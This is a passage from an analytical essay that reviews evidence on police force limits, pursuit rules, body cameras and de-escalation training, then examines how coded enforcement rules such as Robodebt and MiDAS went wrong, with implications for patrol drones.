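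Tennenbaum (1994), in *The Influence of the Garner Decision on Police Use of Deadly Force*, analyzed 4,733 killings by police that departments reported to the FBI between 1976 and 1988. The study used an interrupted time series, which tests whether a monthly count shifted at a known date. In the model, the count varies around a baseline, and about 28 percent of one month's departure from the baseline carries over into the next. The estimated baseline fell 16 percent after March 1985, from 29.4 killings a month to 24.7. Criminal homicides did not change significantly at the same date.

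The comparison between states is more informative than the national total. Police killings fell by 24 percent in states where *Garner* made the law unconstitutional, and by 13 percent in states where the law already met the Court's test. One possible explanation for the second figure is that something other than *Garner* was reducing police killings everywhere. If so, the fair estimate of *Garner*'s effect is the difference between the two groups, which is about one life saved a month in the affected states, compared with nearly five a month in the national total.

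Tennenbaum prefers a reading in which the 13 percent is still an effect of *Garner*, but an indirect one. After the decision, departments across the country tightened their own guidelines, often beyond what the Court required, because shootings brought lawsuits and sometimes riots. This reading fits the slow response of the legislatures. About five years later, two other researchers found that only four of 22 states whose laws the decision undercut had amended them. On either reading, the written limits officers worked under seem to have been their departments' own, so the study can't separate the effect of the Court's rule from that of the stricter departmental rules that followed it.

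Relabeling turns up here too. Killings of people attempting to flee fell by half, while killings of people who had attacked an officer rose slightly. Tennenbaum warns that officers may describe the same shooting differently once the norms change. After a policy change in Memphis, shootings recorded as apprehending a suspect fell by 59 percent and those recorded as defending life rose by 92 percent, with no reduction in the total. But the national decline is in deaths of every kind, and it is much harder to relabel a death out of the count than to change the reason for it. (A department could fail to report it to the FBI, which was voluntary.)

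Limits may do harm that these counts leave out. Tennenbaum cites an economist, Dale Cloninger, who found less non-homicidal violent crime in cities whose police used lethal force more often, and took this as a sign that such force deters crime. A correlation across fifty cities is weak support for that, and the *Garner* analysis found no significant change in criminal homicides. But it didn't examine burglary, the crime that limits on shooting fleeing suspects seem most likely to encourage.

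### Car chases

Research on car chases, unlike the shooting studies, includes a department that loosened its policy. In 1992 the Metro-Dade police in Florida limited pursuits to violent felonies. *Police Pursuit* (Alpert, 1997) reports that chases fell from 279 to 51 the following year. In 1993 the police in Omaha, Nebraska, began to allow chases for more offenses, and the number rose from 17 to 122.

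These are raw counts from two cities with no comparison group, and officers may record a chase as something else to avoid paperwork. But a general trend in one direction can't explain both the rise in Omaha and the fall in Metro-Dade, and ordinary variation is unlikely to have caused changes this large.

Chases can injure people as badly as force can, though the continuum doesn't count them as force. Of more than 1,000 Metro-Dade pursuits between 1990 and 1994, 41 percent involved a personal injury and 75 percent ended in an arrest. If the 228 chases that disappeared had been average, the new rule would have prevented about 93 chases with injuries and about 171 arrests. It probably prevented fewer chases with injuries than that, because it still allowed felony chases, which led to accidents more often than the others. Some of the drivers may have been arrested later anyway. Alpert interviewed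 146 jailed suspects who had fled from police, and more than 70 percent said they would have slowed down once they felt safe, which on city streets meant about two blocks ahead of the police.

National figures show the same pattern. The Bureau of Justice Statistics found that in 2012, agencies that left the decision to the officer had 17 pursuits per 100 officers, compared with 8 at agencies with restrictive rules and 2 at those that discouraged or prohibited pursuits. Some of that gap may exist because departments with few pursuits are more willing to adopt strict rules, since a department that rarely needs to chase anyone gives up little by banning it. PERF (2023) now recommends pursuit only after a violent crime, and only if the suspect poses an imminent threat to commit another. In the same publication, Alpert responds to the objection that crime will rise by saying that no evidence links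 changes in pursuit policy to recent increases in car theft.

The New York order, *Garner* and Metro-Dade's pursuit rule all made policy stricter, and none is a ladder. Most of them depend on facts a supervisor can check without judging how hard a person was resisting, such as whether an officer fired at a car or what crime started a chase. A drone could follow similar rules ("never spray from above two meters," "never follow anyone off the property") without estimating *r*, so the classification errors that undermine a ladder would matter less.

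The results from human officers only partly apply to machines. Officers who could no longer shoot at a fleeing burglar could run after him, radio a description or wait at his home without written instructions to do so. A machine that loses one option has only the others its designers gave it. However, while New York needed a board to make officers take its rules seriously, a programmer can block a forbidden action outright. Reviewers would then have to focus on whether the software recognized the situation correctly.

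### Cameras and the freedom to switch them off

*Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) analyzed ten randomized trials that limited officers' discretion over when to record, not when to use force. The trials involved 2,122 officers and 4,915 shifts, and each shift was randomly assigned to be with or without cameras. On camera shifts, the protocol required officers to record every encounter with the public from the moment they left the car, with a few exceptions such as talks with informants, and to tell people that they were recording. The researchers counted physical force beyond handcuffing, in proportion to arrests.

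Averaged over all ten sites, cameras made no difference. The sites varied a lot, however, and the researchers had planned to sort them by how well they kept to the protocol:

| What officers did | Sites | Force on camera shifts compared with other shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the protocol on both kinds of shift | 3 | 37 percent lower |
| Used their own discretion on both | 4 | No difference |
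| Left cameras off on control shifts, but chose when to record on camera shifts | 3 | 71 percent higher |

This doesn't prove that discretion leads officers to use more force, because the study randomized shifts and did not assign departments to follow or ignore the protocol. The departments that followed it may have had tighter supervision or calmer streets. Two of those three departments were also small, with 22 and 23 frontline officers.

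The 71 percent figure is puzzling because chance decided which shifts within each site had cameras. Ariel and colleagues suggest that officers switched the camera on when an encounter was already turning ugly. That alone can't explain the figure, since equally ugly encounters should have occurred on the shifts without cameras. They also suggest that introducing a camera in the middle of an argument may anger the person and then the officer, which could explain it. A third possibility is that officers with footage reported force they would otherwise have left out. The researchers assumed that officers would leave out force equally often on both kinds of shift, but a camera is one of the few things that might change how often they do.

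An agency can avoid this problem with a drone by giving its pilot no way to stop the recording. None of the trials removed officers' discretion over force itself, so they can't show what effect that would have. At the three sites where force fell by 37 percent, the camera protocol required officers to record every encounter but let them choose whether to talk, grab or strike.

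## Whether judgment can be trained

Training is meant to improve how officers choose between talking, grabbing and striking, while leaving the choice to them. If a course can teach officers to read situations better and use less force, an agency that prefers judgment to fixed escalation rules can use it to make that judgment safer.

American police departments adopted de-escalation training before anyone had tested it on police officers. Demand for the training grew after the killing of Michael Brown in 2014, and in a 2019 survey of 155 large departments, nearly all of those that replied offered some. *Does De-escalation Training Work?* (Engel, McManus and Herold, 2020) looked for evaluations in every profession and found 64, most of them from nursing and psychiatry and none involving police officers.

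Many of the 64 studies were also weak. They lacked a comparable control group, asked staff about their attitudes without recording what they did, or ended after a short time. Trained staff usually reported better attitudes. Most studies that measured behavior found an improvement too, but some found none, and in some cases things got worse.

Engel and Cherkauskas (2026) report in *Reassessing Police De-escalation Training* that evaluations of police courses have begun to accumulate only in the past five years, and that police still have no agreed definition of de-escalation. Some definitions describe a goal, the peaceful end of an encounter, while others list techniques for reaching it. The police in Tempe, Arizona, include "the use of appropriate force" among the techniques.

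### Louisville

The first randomized trial to find that de-escalation training reduced police use of force took place in Louisville, Kentucky. *Examining the Impact of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) De-escalation Training* (Engel, Corsaro and colleagues, 2020) reports the trial, which used a stepped-wedge design. Every group of officers received the same training, but at different times and in random order, so those still waiting served as the comparison.

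Between February and November 2019, the department gave 1,049 officers two eight-hour days of training in ICAT, the program built around the Critical Decision-Making Model. ICAT also covers crisis recognition, communication and tactics, and is meant for encounters with people who are behaving erratically and don't have a gun. The researchers sorted the nine patrol divisions into three groups and randomly chose which group would train first. They counted the people subjected to force each month from January 2018 to April 2020.

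Their model works roughly like this. If *Y*ᵢₜ is the number of people subjected to force in division *i* during month *t*, then

log *E*(*Y*ᵢₜ) = *θ*ᵢ + *ρ*ₜ + *βT*ᵢₜ.

Here *θ*ᵢ accounts for some divisions always being busier than others, and *ρ*ₜ for some months being busier everywhere. *T*ᵢₜ is 0 before a division's training and 1 afterwards, so *β* measures the change that comes with the training. The researchers estimated *β* at −0.329. Since *e* to the power of −0.329 is about 0.72, trained divisions subjected 28 percent fewer people to force than they otherwise would have. Injuries to citizens fell by 26 percent and injuries to officers by 36 percent. The researchers reissued the report in December 2022 with the same three figures.

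These estimates are imprecise. Going by the standard error, the true fall in use of force could be anywhere from about 8 to 44 percent. The estimate for officer injuries is 1.9 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual two-sided threshold of 1.96. The three groups could be trained in only six possible orders, so the divisions trained first could quite easily have been, by chance, ones where use of force was about to fall anyway.

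Arrests also fell, by 11.5 percent, and police use most of their force during arrests. If arrests fell for reasons unrelated to the training, the fair measure is force per arrest, which fell by about 19 percent. If the training led officers to make fewer arrests, its effect is the full 28 percent drop in force. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations. Louisville also told its officers to make fewer traffic stops from the summer of 2019 and extensively revised its force policy that October. The model removes the effect of any change that affects every division equally, but a limit on traffic stops probably matters more in some neighborhoods than in others.

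Four to six months after the course, the officers rated the decision model less favorably than they had at first on ten of eleven survey questions. The skill they most often reported using was the "reaction gap," which means moving to keep a safe position and distance from the person. So force may have fallen less because officers weighed circumstances carefully than because they got into the habit of standing farther back, which a city could program into a drone as a simple rule.

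### Indianapolis, and some smaller or less clear results

Engel, Corsaro and colleagues repeated the experiment in Indianapolis (*Evaluation of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) Training*, 2025). The department was short of staff, so it cut the course to eight hours and dropped the practice scenarios. It trained 1,563 officers in 2022 and 2023, again in random order. The number of people subjected to force fell by 19.6 percent and the number injured by 25.2 percent, and both fell by more than arrests did. Injuries to officers did not rise significantly, but they also did not show the large drop seen in Louisville.

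The surveys alone would have given a gloomier picture. Right after the course, 69 percent of officers called it useful and 66 percent would have recommended it. Four months later those shares were 54 and 47 percent, and attitudes toward force had often gone back to where they started. Only attitudes toward people in crisis were still clearly better. In Louisville it had been the other way round, with the change in attitudes toward force lasting and the change toward people in crisis fading. Yet force fell in both cities, so attitude surveys seem to be a poor guide to what officers do on the street. (Only a third of the Indianapolis patrol officers who received the later survey answered it, which makes them a poorer guide still.)

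McLean and colleagues (2020) ran a randomized trial of a police training course called Tact, Tactics, and Trust in Fayetteville, North Carolina, and Tucson, Arizona. Officers' attitudes improved, but the researchers detected no change in their behavior. A trial in Virginia Beach, reported in 2026, found that officers communicated better after training but did not use less force.

Tempe wrote its own course around the acronym PATROL, which stands for planning, assessment, time, redeploying, other resources and lines of communication. In *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings*, a report for the American Institutes for Research, Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues (2025) report reductions in force of roughly 30 to 50 percent across the randomized trials in Louisville and Tempe. The Louisville report gives 28 percent, which is below that range, so the range is too imprecise to show how large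 the effect in Tempe was.

Goh (2021) compared the police in Camden, New Jersey, with a "synthetic control," a weighted mixture of other departments chosen to match Camden before the training, and found about 40 percent fewer serious uses of force across the Camden department. But trained officers did no better than untrained ones. Perhaps the whole department changed for reasons that had little to do with the training, since Camden had also dissolved its old police force and built a new one.

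Sanders, Bancroft and colleagues (2025) ran a stepped-wedge trial of the College of Policing's new national personal safety course, which covers the use of force, in one English force. A summary for police trainers, *Training Changed. Force Dropped. No Added Risk to Officers*, reports that use of force fell without added risk to officers. English officers already work with the national decision model, so better training apparently made a difference even where a judgment framework was long established.

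### Chicago's course in second thoughts

ICAT mixes judgment with tactics, so its trials can't isolate the value of judgment. A Chicago course comes closer to doing so. The economist Oeindrila Dube, the behavioral scientist Anuj Shah and Sandy Jo MacArthur of the University of Chicago Crime Lab designed it with help from police trainers and tested it on 2,070 officers. Their paper, *A Cognitive View of Policing* (2023), starts from the idea that officers often use unnecessary force because they settle too quickly on one explanation of what they see. An officer might see something glint in a man's hand and take it for a gun, or see a teenager run away after throwing a bottle and assume he is guilty of a more serious offense than littering.

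The course, Situational Decision-making, takes 16 hours in four sessions, usually with several weeks between them. It follows five steps:

1. Notice your own stress or anger.
2. Bring it under control, for example with a breathing exercise.
3. Think of more than one explanation for what is happening.
4. Think of more than one way to respond.
5. Consider where each response would lead.

Officers also learn to recognize "thinking traps," a term adapted from cognitive behavioral therapy. These include expecting the worst, taking rudeness personally, and looking only for evidence that fits a first impression. In one exercise, officers describe a scene as a camera would record it, so they can say that a man put his hand in his pocket but not that he was disrespectful. In another, they watch a video, privately write down what they think is going on, and then learn that colleagues with the same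 training interpreted it differently. On patrol, they are supposed to ask themselves, "What else could I be missing?"

The course is an unusually clean test of contextual judgment because it doesn't instruct officers to take particular actions, such as waiting or stepping back. Any change in their use of force has to come from how they interpret situations and choose what to do.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,059 officers to the course and 1,011 to a control group within each police unit and shift, so that trained and untrained officers worked in similar places at similar hours. Chicago required 32 hours of training that year, which the control group filled with other police courses. The researchers compared all officers by assigned group, including those who missed some or all of their sessions, because counting only the keenest could have made the course look more effective than it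 was.

About four months after the course, 1,696 of the officers took a set of tests. In one, they watched a nine-second video in which a driver stops, jumps out and runs to open a rear door. Small details show that he is near a hospital. When asked what he might be doing, about 64 percent of trained officers gave at least one explanation in which he needed help, compared with 58 percent of control officers. When shown ambiguous photographs, such as one of a man reaching through a car window, trained officers remembered more details that counted against their conclusion. They also made decisions slightly faster, although the researchers had expected them to take longer.

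The trained officers did not become too hesitant to shoot, either. In a simulator, they were more likely than the others to shoot at people who posed a deadly threat, and no more likely to shoot at people who didn't. They had practiced more on the simulator, though, which may explain part of the difference.

Results from the street covered the same four months:

| Outcome | Control group | Change with training |
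|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal force, per 1,000 officers a month | 38.1 | −8.9 (−23%) |
| Discretionary arrests, per 1,000 officers a month | 36.8 | −8.5 (−23%) |
| Days off for injury, per officer a month | 1.18 | −0.57 (−49%) |

The discretionary arrests were for things like disobeying an officer or disorderly conduct, where irritation may play a large part. Trained officers' overall activity, including traffic stops and recovered guns, did not fall, so they weren't simply avoiding work. They arrested 11 percent fewer Black people, with no significant change for other groups, although the course barely mentions race.

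The fall in the use of force is based on small numbers, roughly 150 uses in the control group and 120 in the trained group, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 47 percent drop to no change. The drop in injuries is statistically stronger, but it would be surprising if a thinking course really halved them. The researchers had not planned to analyze injuries, most police injuries have nothing to do with force, and a few officers on long sick leave can shift the average a lot.

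Lethal force was too rare for the trial to show whether the training reduced it. All 2,070 officers together were involved in 20 such incidents in the year after the training. If the course had reduced lethal force as much as it seems to have reduced other force, two groups of equal size would have split those incidents about 11 to 9, which would be impossible to distinguish from chance. This gap matters a lot to anyone who wants to cite the trial in favor of machines that kill, though it matters little for a drone armed with pepper spray.

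### How long the effect lasts

Dube and colleagues followed the officers for a year. In months five to eight, the estimated effect on non-lethal force was almost zero. In months nine to twelve, force was lower by an estimated 4.6 uses per 1,000 officers a month, which was about half the original effect and not statistically significant. Discretionary arrests stayed down through month eight and then returned to the control group's level. Over the whole year, force was lower by 12 percent and discretionary arrests by 18 percent.

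The effect seems to fade, but the data can't show when. The estimates for force are uncertain enough that the effect could also have stayed the same all year. Dube and colleagues conclude that officers would need refresher courses. The original 16 hours cost $807 to $864 per officer, so a department could probably afford refreshers, but nobody has tested whether a second course restores the first one's effect.

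The ICAT trials provide less evidence about whether changes in behavior fade. Louisville's last group began its post-training period in October 2019, and the data end the following April. Because the stepped-wedge design trains every officer, no untrained group remained for comparison after October, when fading would begin to show.

People can forget their training over time, but a learned model trained to look for other explanations will keep doing so equally well unless someone changes the model or its inputs. However, an update can undo that training in every drone in the fleet at once. A city would therefore want to repeat its tests after each update rather than on a fixed schedule.

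Other parts of the Chicago course, such as breathing exercises to slow the pulse, don't apply to drones. If the course worked mainly by calming angry officers, its success suggests little about machines. The tests of interpretation give some reason to think it did more, because trained officers noticed more in photographs that gave them no reason to be angry. Software could also look for a second explanation, as the learned model did with the deaf man in the rail yard.

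### Why the results differ

It is tempting to explain why training worked in one city and not in another before checking whether the results differ by more than chance. For the three trials with the fullest figures, they may not:

| | Louisville | Indianapolis | Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of course | 16 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
| What chance decided | The order of training | The order of training | Which officers took the course |
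| What the researchers counted | People subjected to force | People subjected to force | Uses of non-lethal force, for each officer involved |
| Change in force | −28% | −20% | −23% over four months, −12% over a year |

The Indianapolis figure lies well inside the margins of error for the other two cities, so these data don't show that training with half the hours and no practice scenarios had a weaker effect. Indianapolis had also been promoting de-escalation through its policies, other courses and record-keeping. Fewer than half its officers agreed that ICAT had taught them new things, so the eight hours of training may have worked partly as a reminder.

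One possible explanation for why no change was found in Fayetteville, Tucson and Virginia Beach is the content of the courses. A course that mostly teaches officers to speak politely may make them politer without changing how often they use force, though that would still have some value for the people they stop. Chicago's course focused on the moment when officers misread a situation, and ICAT taught officers to keep their distance. Both bear more directly on whether a struggle starts.

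Supervision may also affect whether officers keep using their training. In Louisville, more than 40 percent of officers said their immediate supervisor reinforced the training once a month or never. In Indianapolis, fewer than 15 percent reported weekly reinforcement, even though 84 percent of supervisors felt confident using the skills with their own officers. Engel and colleagues found in Indianapolis that support from peers and supervisors helped predict which officers kept using what they had learned. The support may have caused this, or some squads may have been keen on the training from the start. *Can You Build a Better Cop?* (Owens, Weisburd and colleagues, 2018) provides better evidence. In this experiment, supervisors talked officers through how they had made decisions in recent encounters. Six weeks later, those officers were less likely to make arrests.

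The answer also depends on what researchers count. Louisville's figures leave out simple control holds unless somebody was hurt, whereas Chicago's include wristlocks. If a course led officers to replace punches with firm grips, a department that doesn't record grips would report less force, while one that does might report no decrease. Successful de-escalation is even harder to count because it leaves no force report. Engel and Cherkauskas write that supervisors in Oklahoma City recorded some form of de-escalation in nearly 90 percent of more than 1,300 use-of-force reports, but those reports cover only encounters in which it did not prevent force.

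The results also depend on officers reporting their own use of force, and a course that teaches them force is a last resort may make them more likely to leave out a minor shove. Chicago's system reduces this risk a little by attributing each incident to every officer involved. Many of the evaluators also had a stake in the results. Dube and colleagues tested a course they had designed, and Engel led both ICAT trials, although the Police Executive Research Forum created that program. Random assignment guards against much of the potential bias, but a trial by independent researchers would still be welcome.

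### Nobody has tested training against a ladder

None of these trials compared trained judgment with a fixed escalation policy. Louisville's officers worked throughout under a written force policy that had defined passive and active resistance since 2015. Chicago's officers had to know how their department's policy classified a person's behavior and what level of force it authorized in response, and the researchers tested them on this. The control groups followed the same rules as the trained officers, but without the training.

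Let *F*(*L*) be the amount of force in a department that has only written limits, *F*(*J*) the amount in one that relies on trained judgment alone, and *F*(*L* + *J*) the amount in one that has both. The trials estimate

*F*(*L* + *J*) − *F*(*L*).

People who want to replace the ladder with judgment need to know *F*(*J*) − *F*(*L*), which no trial has measured. Subtracting a result for training from a result for written limits wouldn't give this difference, because the effect of each may depend on the other. For example, officers who learn to look for a second explanation may do well because a firm limit restrains them while they think.

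So the evidence best fits a policy that limits force but lets officers use judgment within that limit. The training reduces the force officers choose without changing the limit. A script would prevent this kind of improvement, because an officer who thought of a second explanation would still have to carry out the next step.

Written policies can also depend on training. By 2021, 77 of the 100 largest American cities had policies that required de-escalation when possible. These policies require officers to use judgment but, without training, give them little idea how.

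Engineers could test drone software in simulation by giving the same thousand encounters to a version with only a ceiling on force, a version with only a learned model, and a version with both. A police chief could hardly run the full experiment with officers, because it would require suspending the force policy for half the department.

### Policies and training in one average

The nearest thing to a direct comparison is the meta-analysis by Jefferys and colleagues. They screened 4,510 records for American studies of anything meant to reduce police force, kept only randomized trials and studies with a sound comparison group, and ended up with 18. Across all of them, force was 11 percent lower where a reform was in place, but the margin of error included zero. They then separated the reforms whose main part was a policy from those that were training, pooling effects on force with effects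 on citizens' complaints:

| Type of reform | Studies | Average change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 13 | −16% | −32% to +4% |
| Training | 5 | −5% | −27% to +23% |

These averages do not show that rules work better, because neither is statistically distinguishable from zero or from the other. The word "policy" is also misleading here. Of the 20 versions of a policy tested in the 13 studies, 11 were body cameras, four were forms of federal oversight, and four were educational requirements for new recruits. None was a force continuum, and none was a ban on shooting at cars or fleeing suspects, which is the kind of limit with the best record in older research.

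The training average includes Louisville, Tempe and Camden, along with a course on treating people fairly and a program called the Officer-Civilian Interaction School. It doesn't include the Chicago trial of Situational Decision-making, and the Indianapolis results came out too late to be included. Adding those two would probably improve the average.

The only reforms with a statistically significant effect were those that officers had volunteered for, where force and complaints fell by 31 percent. That figure comes from two camera trials, and volunteers may be more willing to switch their cameras on. It is still a reason for caution about mandatory courses, since the officers who most need training may be the least inclined to listen, a problem that does not arise with a drone's software.

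Only one of the 20 policies directly restricted a weapon. A federal appeals court had ruled that police in several states could use electric-shock weapons only against people who posed an immediate danger. Boehme and colleagues (2022) compared those states with others and estimated that the limit was followed by 2.9 more police shootings a month. If that is right, some officers who could no longer use a shock weapon used a gun instead, so a stricter rule on one level of force led to more use of the highest. Officers who arrive after a drone can make the same substitution, even if the drone itself carries nothing stronger than pepper spray.

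## What happens when enforcement rules become software

A police officer interprets a written limit each time she applies it, but programmers who build that limit into a machine interpret it once, in advance, for every case. Supporters of "rules as code," the practice of writing laws in a form that computers can run, see this as a strength. *The Legislative Recipe* (2021) reports the view of the OECD, a policy organization of mostly wealthy countries, that such laws leave less to individual interpretation and stay closer to what lawmakers intended. That depends on whether different programmers would turn the same clear rule into the same program.

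### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

A speed limit should be easy to automate, since the software only has to compare two numbers. For *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti recorded the speed of a Toyota Prius over an hour-long commute and gave 52 programmers the readings and the route's speed limits. The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). Each worked alone on a program that counted violations and issued mock tickets.

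According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability*, the results ranged from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, a later article by Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), puts the high end at more than 500 tickets for a single trip. The road normally had at most two police cars on it, and often none.

The results varied partly because the groups received different instructions. One group was told to code the letter of the law and another to code its intent, which would let a programmer tolerate minor infractions. A third group received a written specification that a lawyer and a computer scientist had checked. Its programs still differed from one another, but by less than the other groups' did.

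An example shows how the same drive can produce such different totals. Suppose the limit is 55 miles an hour and the sensor takes one reading a second. A driver holds 57 or 58 for five minutes, except that she slows to 55 three times, for two seconds each. The sensor takes 300 readings, of which 294 are over the limit.

| What the program counts | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Every reading above 55 | 294 |
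| Every unbroken stretch above 55 | 4 |
| Every stretch, ignoring dips shorter than ten seconds | 1 |
| Only speeds more than 5 miles an hour over the limit | 0 |

If *v*ᵢ is the speed at reading *i*, the first program counts the readings where *v*ᵢ > 55. The second also requires *v*ᵢ₋₁ ≤ 55, so it counts only the start of each stretch above 55. For the same drive, a sensor that took ten readings a second would raise the first total to 2,940 and leave the other three unchanged. None of these programs has a bug, and the first three follow the law as written.

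The experiment exaggerates the problem somewhat. The students had no legal training, and a real traffic authority would tell its programmers how much speeding to tolerate. An ordinary roadside camera also catches a car at one spot, so it never has to divide a five-minute drive into offenses. But a patrol drone that follows someone would have to divide that person's conduct into separate offenses. If a city allows one burst of pepper spray per attack, the software has to count three punches in four seconds as either one attack or three.

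Software that enforces the letter of the law can also punish people who are trying to obey it. The Prius went over the limit on hilly stretches even with cruise control set at the limit. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), when the researchers asked the programmers whether they would like to drive on roads policed by their own software, they all said no. One then said she might if she could write in a secret exception for herself.

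### Adding a lawyer

Software that applies the law can misstate it even when legal experts help write it. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) watched 15 teams turn part of the US bankruptcy statute into a tool that tells ordinary people how the law applies to them. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. Most of the tools, including those from teams with a legal expert, gave wrong legal advice and made the law seem stricter than it is. The participants didn't notice the errors, and the computer scientists in particular were overconfident in their tools.

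Results from fifteen student teams can't show how often professionals make mistakes. Still, the direction of the students' mistakes is worrying for enforcement, because a program that overstates the law punishes people who haven't broken it.

Professionals can also lose parts of a law when they turn it into software. *Catala* (2021), a paper on a programming language for legislation, describes how French government agencies build legal software. Lawyers write a detailed specification from the statute, and programmers code from that specification, often without looking at the statute. If the lawyers leave something out, programmers who haven't read the statute have no opportunity to notice.

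Testing may not catch the omission either. A program can check that drone software blocks every forbidden pairing of resistance and response, but if the engineer has misread the policy, the test will contain the same misreading. To avoid this problem, Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, coded the Korean rules on which firms count as small or medium-sized and compared the results with what listed companies had disclosed in 10,901 yearly records. The first version agreed with 83 to 86 percent of the records. Adding a single transitional provision, which is not in the main text of the statute, raised agreement to 89 or 90 percent.

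Companies can misreport their status, so the remaining disagreements aren't all errors in the code. But the exercise shows why a test needs answers from someone other than the programmer. Bae also had four AI models code the rules, and their programs too could score better against Bae's own reading than against the records. An Australian study that Bae cites suggests a precaution that takes less work, which is to agree on what the key terms mean before coding. Legally trained people who coded parts of the Copyright Act produced diverging versions unless they did this first.

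### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme built a misreading of the law into software that also collected money. Under Australian law, a person's unemployment benefit depended on her earnings in each fortnight. The tax office had only her total earnings for a year or other long period. When that total didn't match what she had told the welfare agency, the agency wrote asking her to explain, which could mean finding payslips from years before. If she didn't reply or couldn't find them, the software divided the total evenly among the fortnights and treated the result as her income.

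A woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. This example uses simplified rates, with a full benefit of A$500 that falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100.

- Her annual income is 13 × 2,000 = A$26,000.
- The software spreads it over 26 fortnights, which makes A$1,000 each.
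- With that income her benefit would be 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50, not A$500.
- It therefore finds an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, or A$5,850 in all.

She owes nothing. Every figure she and her employer supplied was correct, and so was the arithmetic. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but people on benefits often have casual or seasonal work.

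The government piloted the scheme in 2015 and stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019. That same month, it conceded in court that a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato, a former student, was invalid. When the Federal Court approved the first class-action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. According to AAP News' *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, some people went without food or fell into extreme debt, and some died by suicide.

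In 2023, a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal." It also found that the responsible department's lawyers had advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way was not consistent with the law.

In 2020 the government promised to refund A$721 million it had collected. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes the 2021 agreement, which added A$112 million, including legal costs, in place of interest on the money. On June 23, 2026, the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports about 125,000 recipients, which works out to an average of about A$3,800 each.

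### MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to determine whether claimants had committed fraud. MiDAS compared what claimants and employers had reported and treated a mismatch as a sign of fraud.

Averaging again caused some of the mismatches. Suppose a man earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, is laid off, and claims $300 a week for the remaining eight. His employer reports $6,500 for the quarter. MiDAS could spread that over all 13 weeks, so that he seemed to have earned $500 in each of the eight weeks when he reported no earnings.

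The system then sent him a questionnaire that included a question about whether he had intentionally given false information. It often went to an online account that he had no reason to check after he stopped claiming benefits. If he didn't answer within about ten days, the software could find him guilty of fraud. Michigan's penalty at the time was up to four times the disputed benefits, on top of repayment. With the maximum penalty, he would owe $12,000 on $2,400 of benefits, before interest, and the state could take it from his wages and tax refunds.

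The state later reviewed the fraud findings it had issued up to August 2015. The software alone had made about 40,000 of them, and 85 percent of those were wrong. An employee had played some part in about 22,600 others, of which 44 percent were wrong. This is one of the few direct comparisons between software acting alone and software with a person involved, and the error rate was lower with a person involved. But the assignment of cases wasn't random, so employees may have received clearer ones. Employee involvement was also a weak safeguard, since nearly half of those findings were still wrong.

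Michigan refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the state's supreme court held that the victims could sue for violations of their right to due process, meaning fair notice and a fair chance to respond. Later that year the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

### Three faults

These systems went wrong in three ways, and each needs a different repair.

A program can apply the wrong rule to accurate data. Robodebt had accurate tax data, but its code averaged annual income when the law required the income for each fortnight. Better annual data would not have helped, because the false figures came from the averaging the program was designed to do, not from errors in data entry or measurement.

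A program can also apply the right rule to a wrong fact. Few people object to penalizing someone who deliberately cheats the unemployment system. But MiDAS recorded a mismatch or an unopened message as deceit, and penalized people whose intent nobody had examined.

An auditor can tell these faults apart by entering the true facts by hand and running the program again. If the answer is now right, the original facts were wrong. Otherwise, the rule needs to be changed. The same test would show whether a patrol drone sprayed a frightened woman because its software misclassified her flinch as a struggle or because the city's table was too harsh.

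The remaining fault is that objections don't reach anyone who can correct the system. In Michigan, the state's auditor general found in 2016 that most calls to the agency went unanswered. In Australia, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in March 2017 and several times afterwards that an average didn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal those rulings, but it kept averaging. Carney could cancel the debt of the person appealing, but he had no power over the program.

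An appeal can work perfectly for the few people who bring one without helping anyone else. But a sergeant who sees that an officer has misunderstood a policy can correct him before his next shift, which also helps people who would never have appealed.

### Finding the error and undoing it

Even after these disasters, defenders of coded rules can point out that a program makes the same mistake in every similar case, so once someone finds it, the agency can search its records and correct it for everyone. Nobody could do that for a thousand officers who had each misjudged people in their own way. Australia identified the debts based on averages, and Michigan re-examined more than 60,000 fraud findings. Both governments then returned money to people who had never complained.

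This defense is right about what software makes possible, but it assumes that someone will check the system soon, and neither government did. MiDAS made fraud findings on its own for 22 months. Robodebt continued for about two years and eight months after Carney's first ruling, and for nearly five years after the department's lawyers gave their warning.

Speed makes such delays expensive. The number of people wronged is roughly

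cases per week × share that are wrong × weeks until someone stops it.

Australian welfare staff had been following up about 20,000 income mismatches a year. The automated scheme at first sent out about that many letters a week. If the same share of cases is wrong, a software mistake does as much damage in a week as a mistake in the old procedure did in a year, so an agency has to catch it 52 times as fast to keep the damage from growing.

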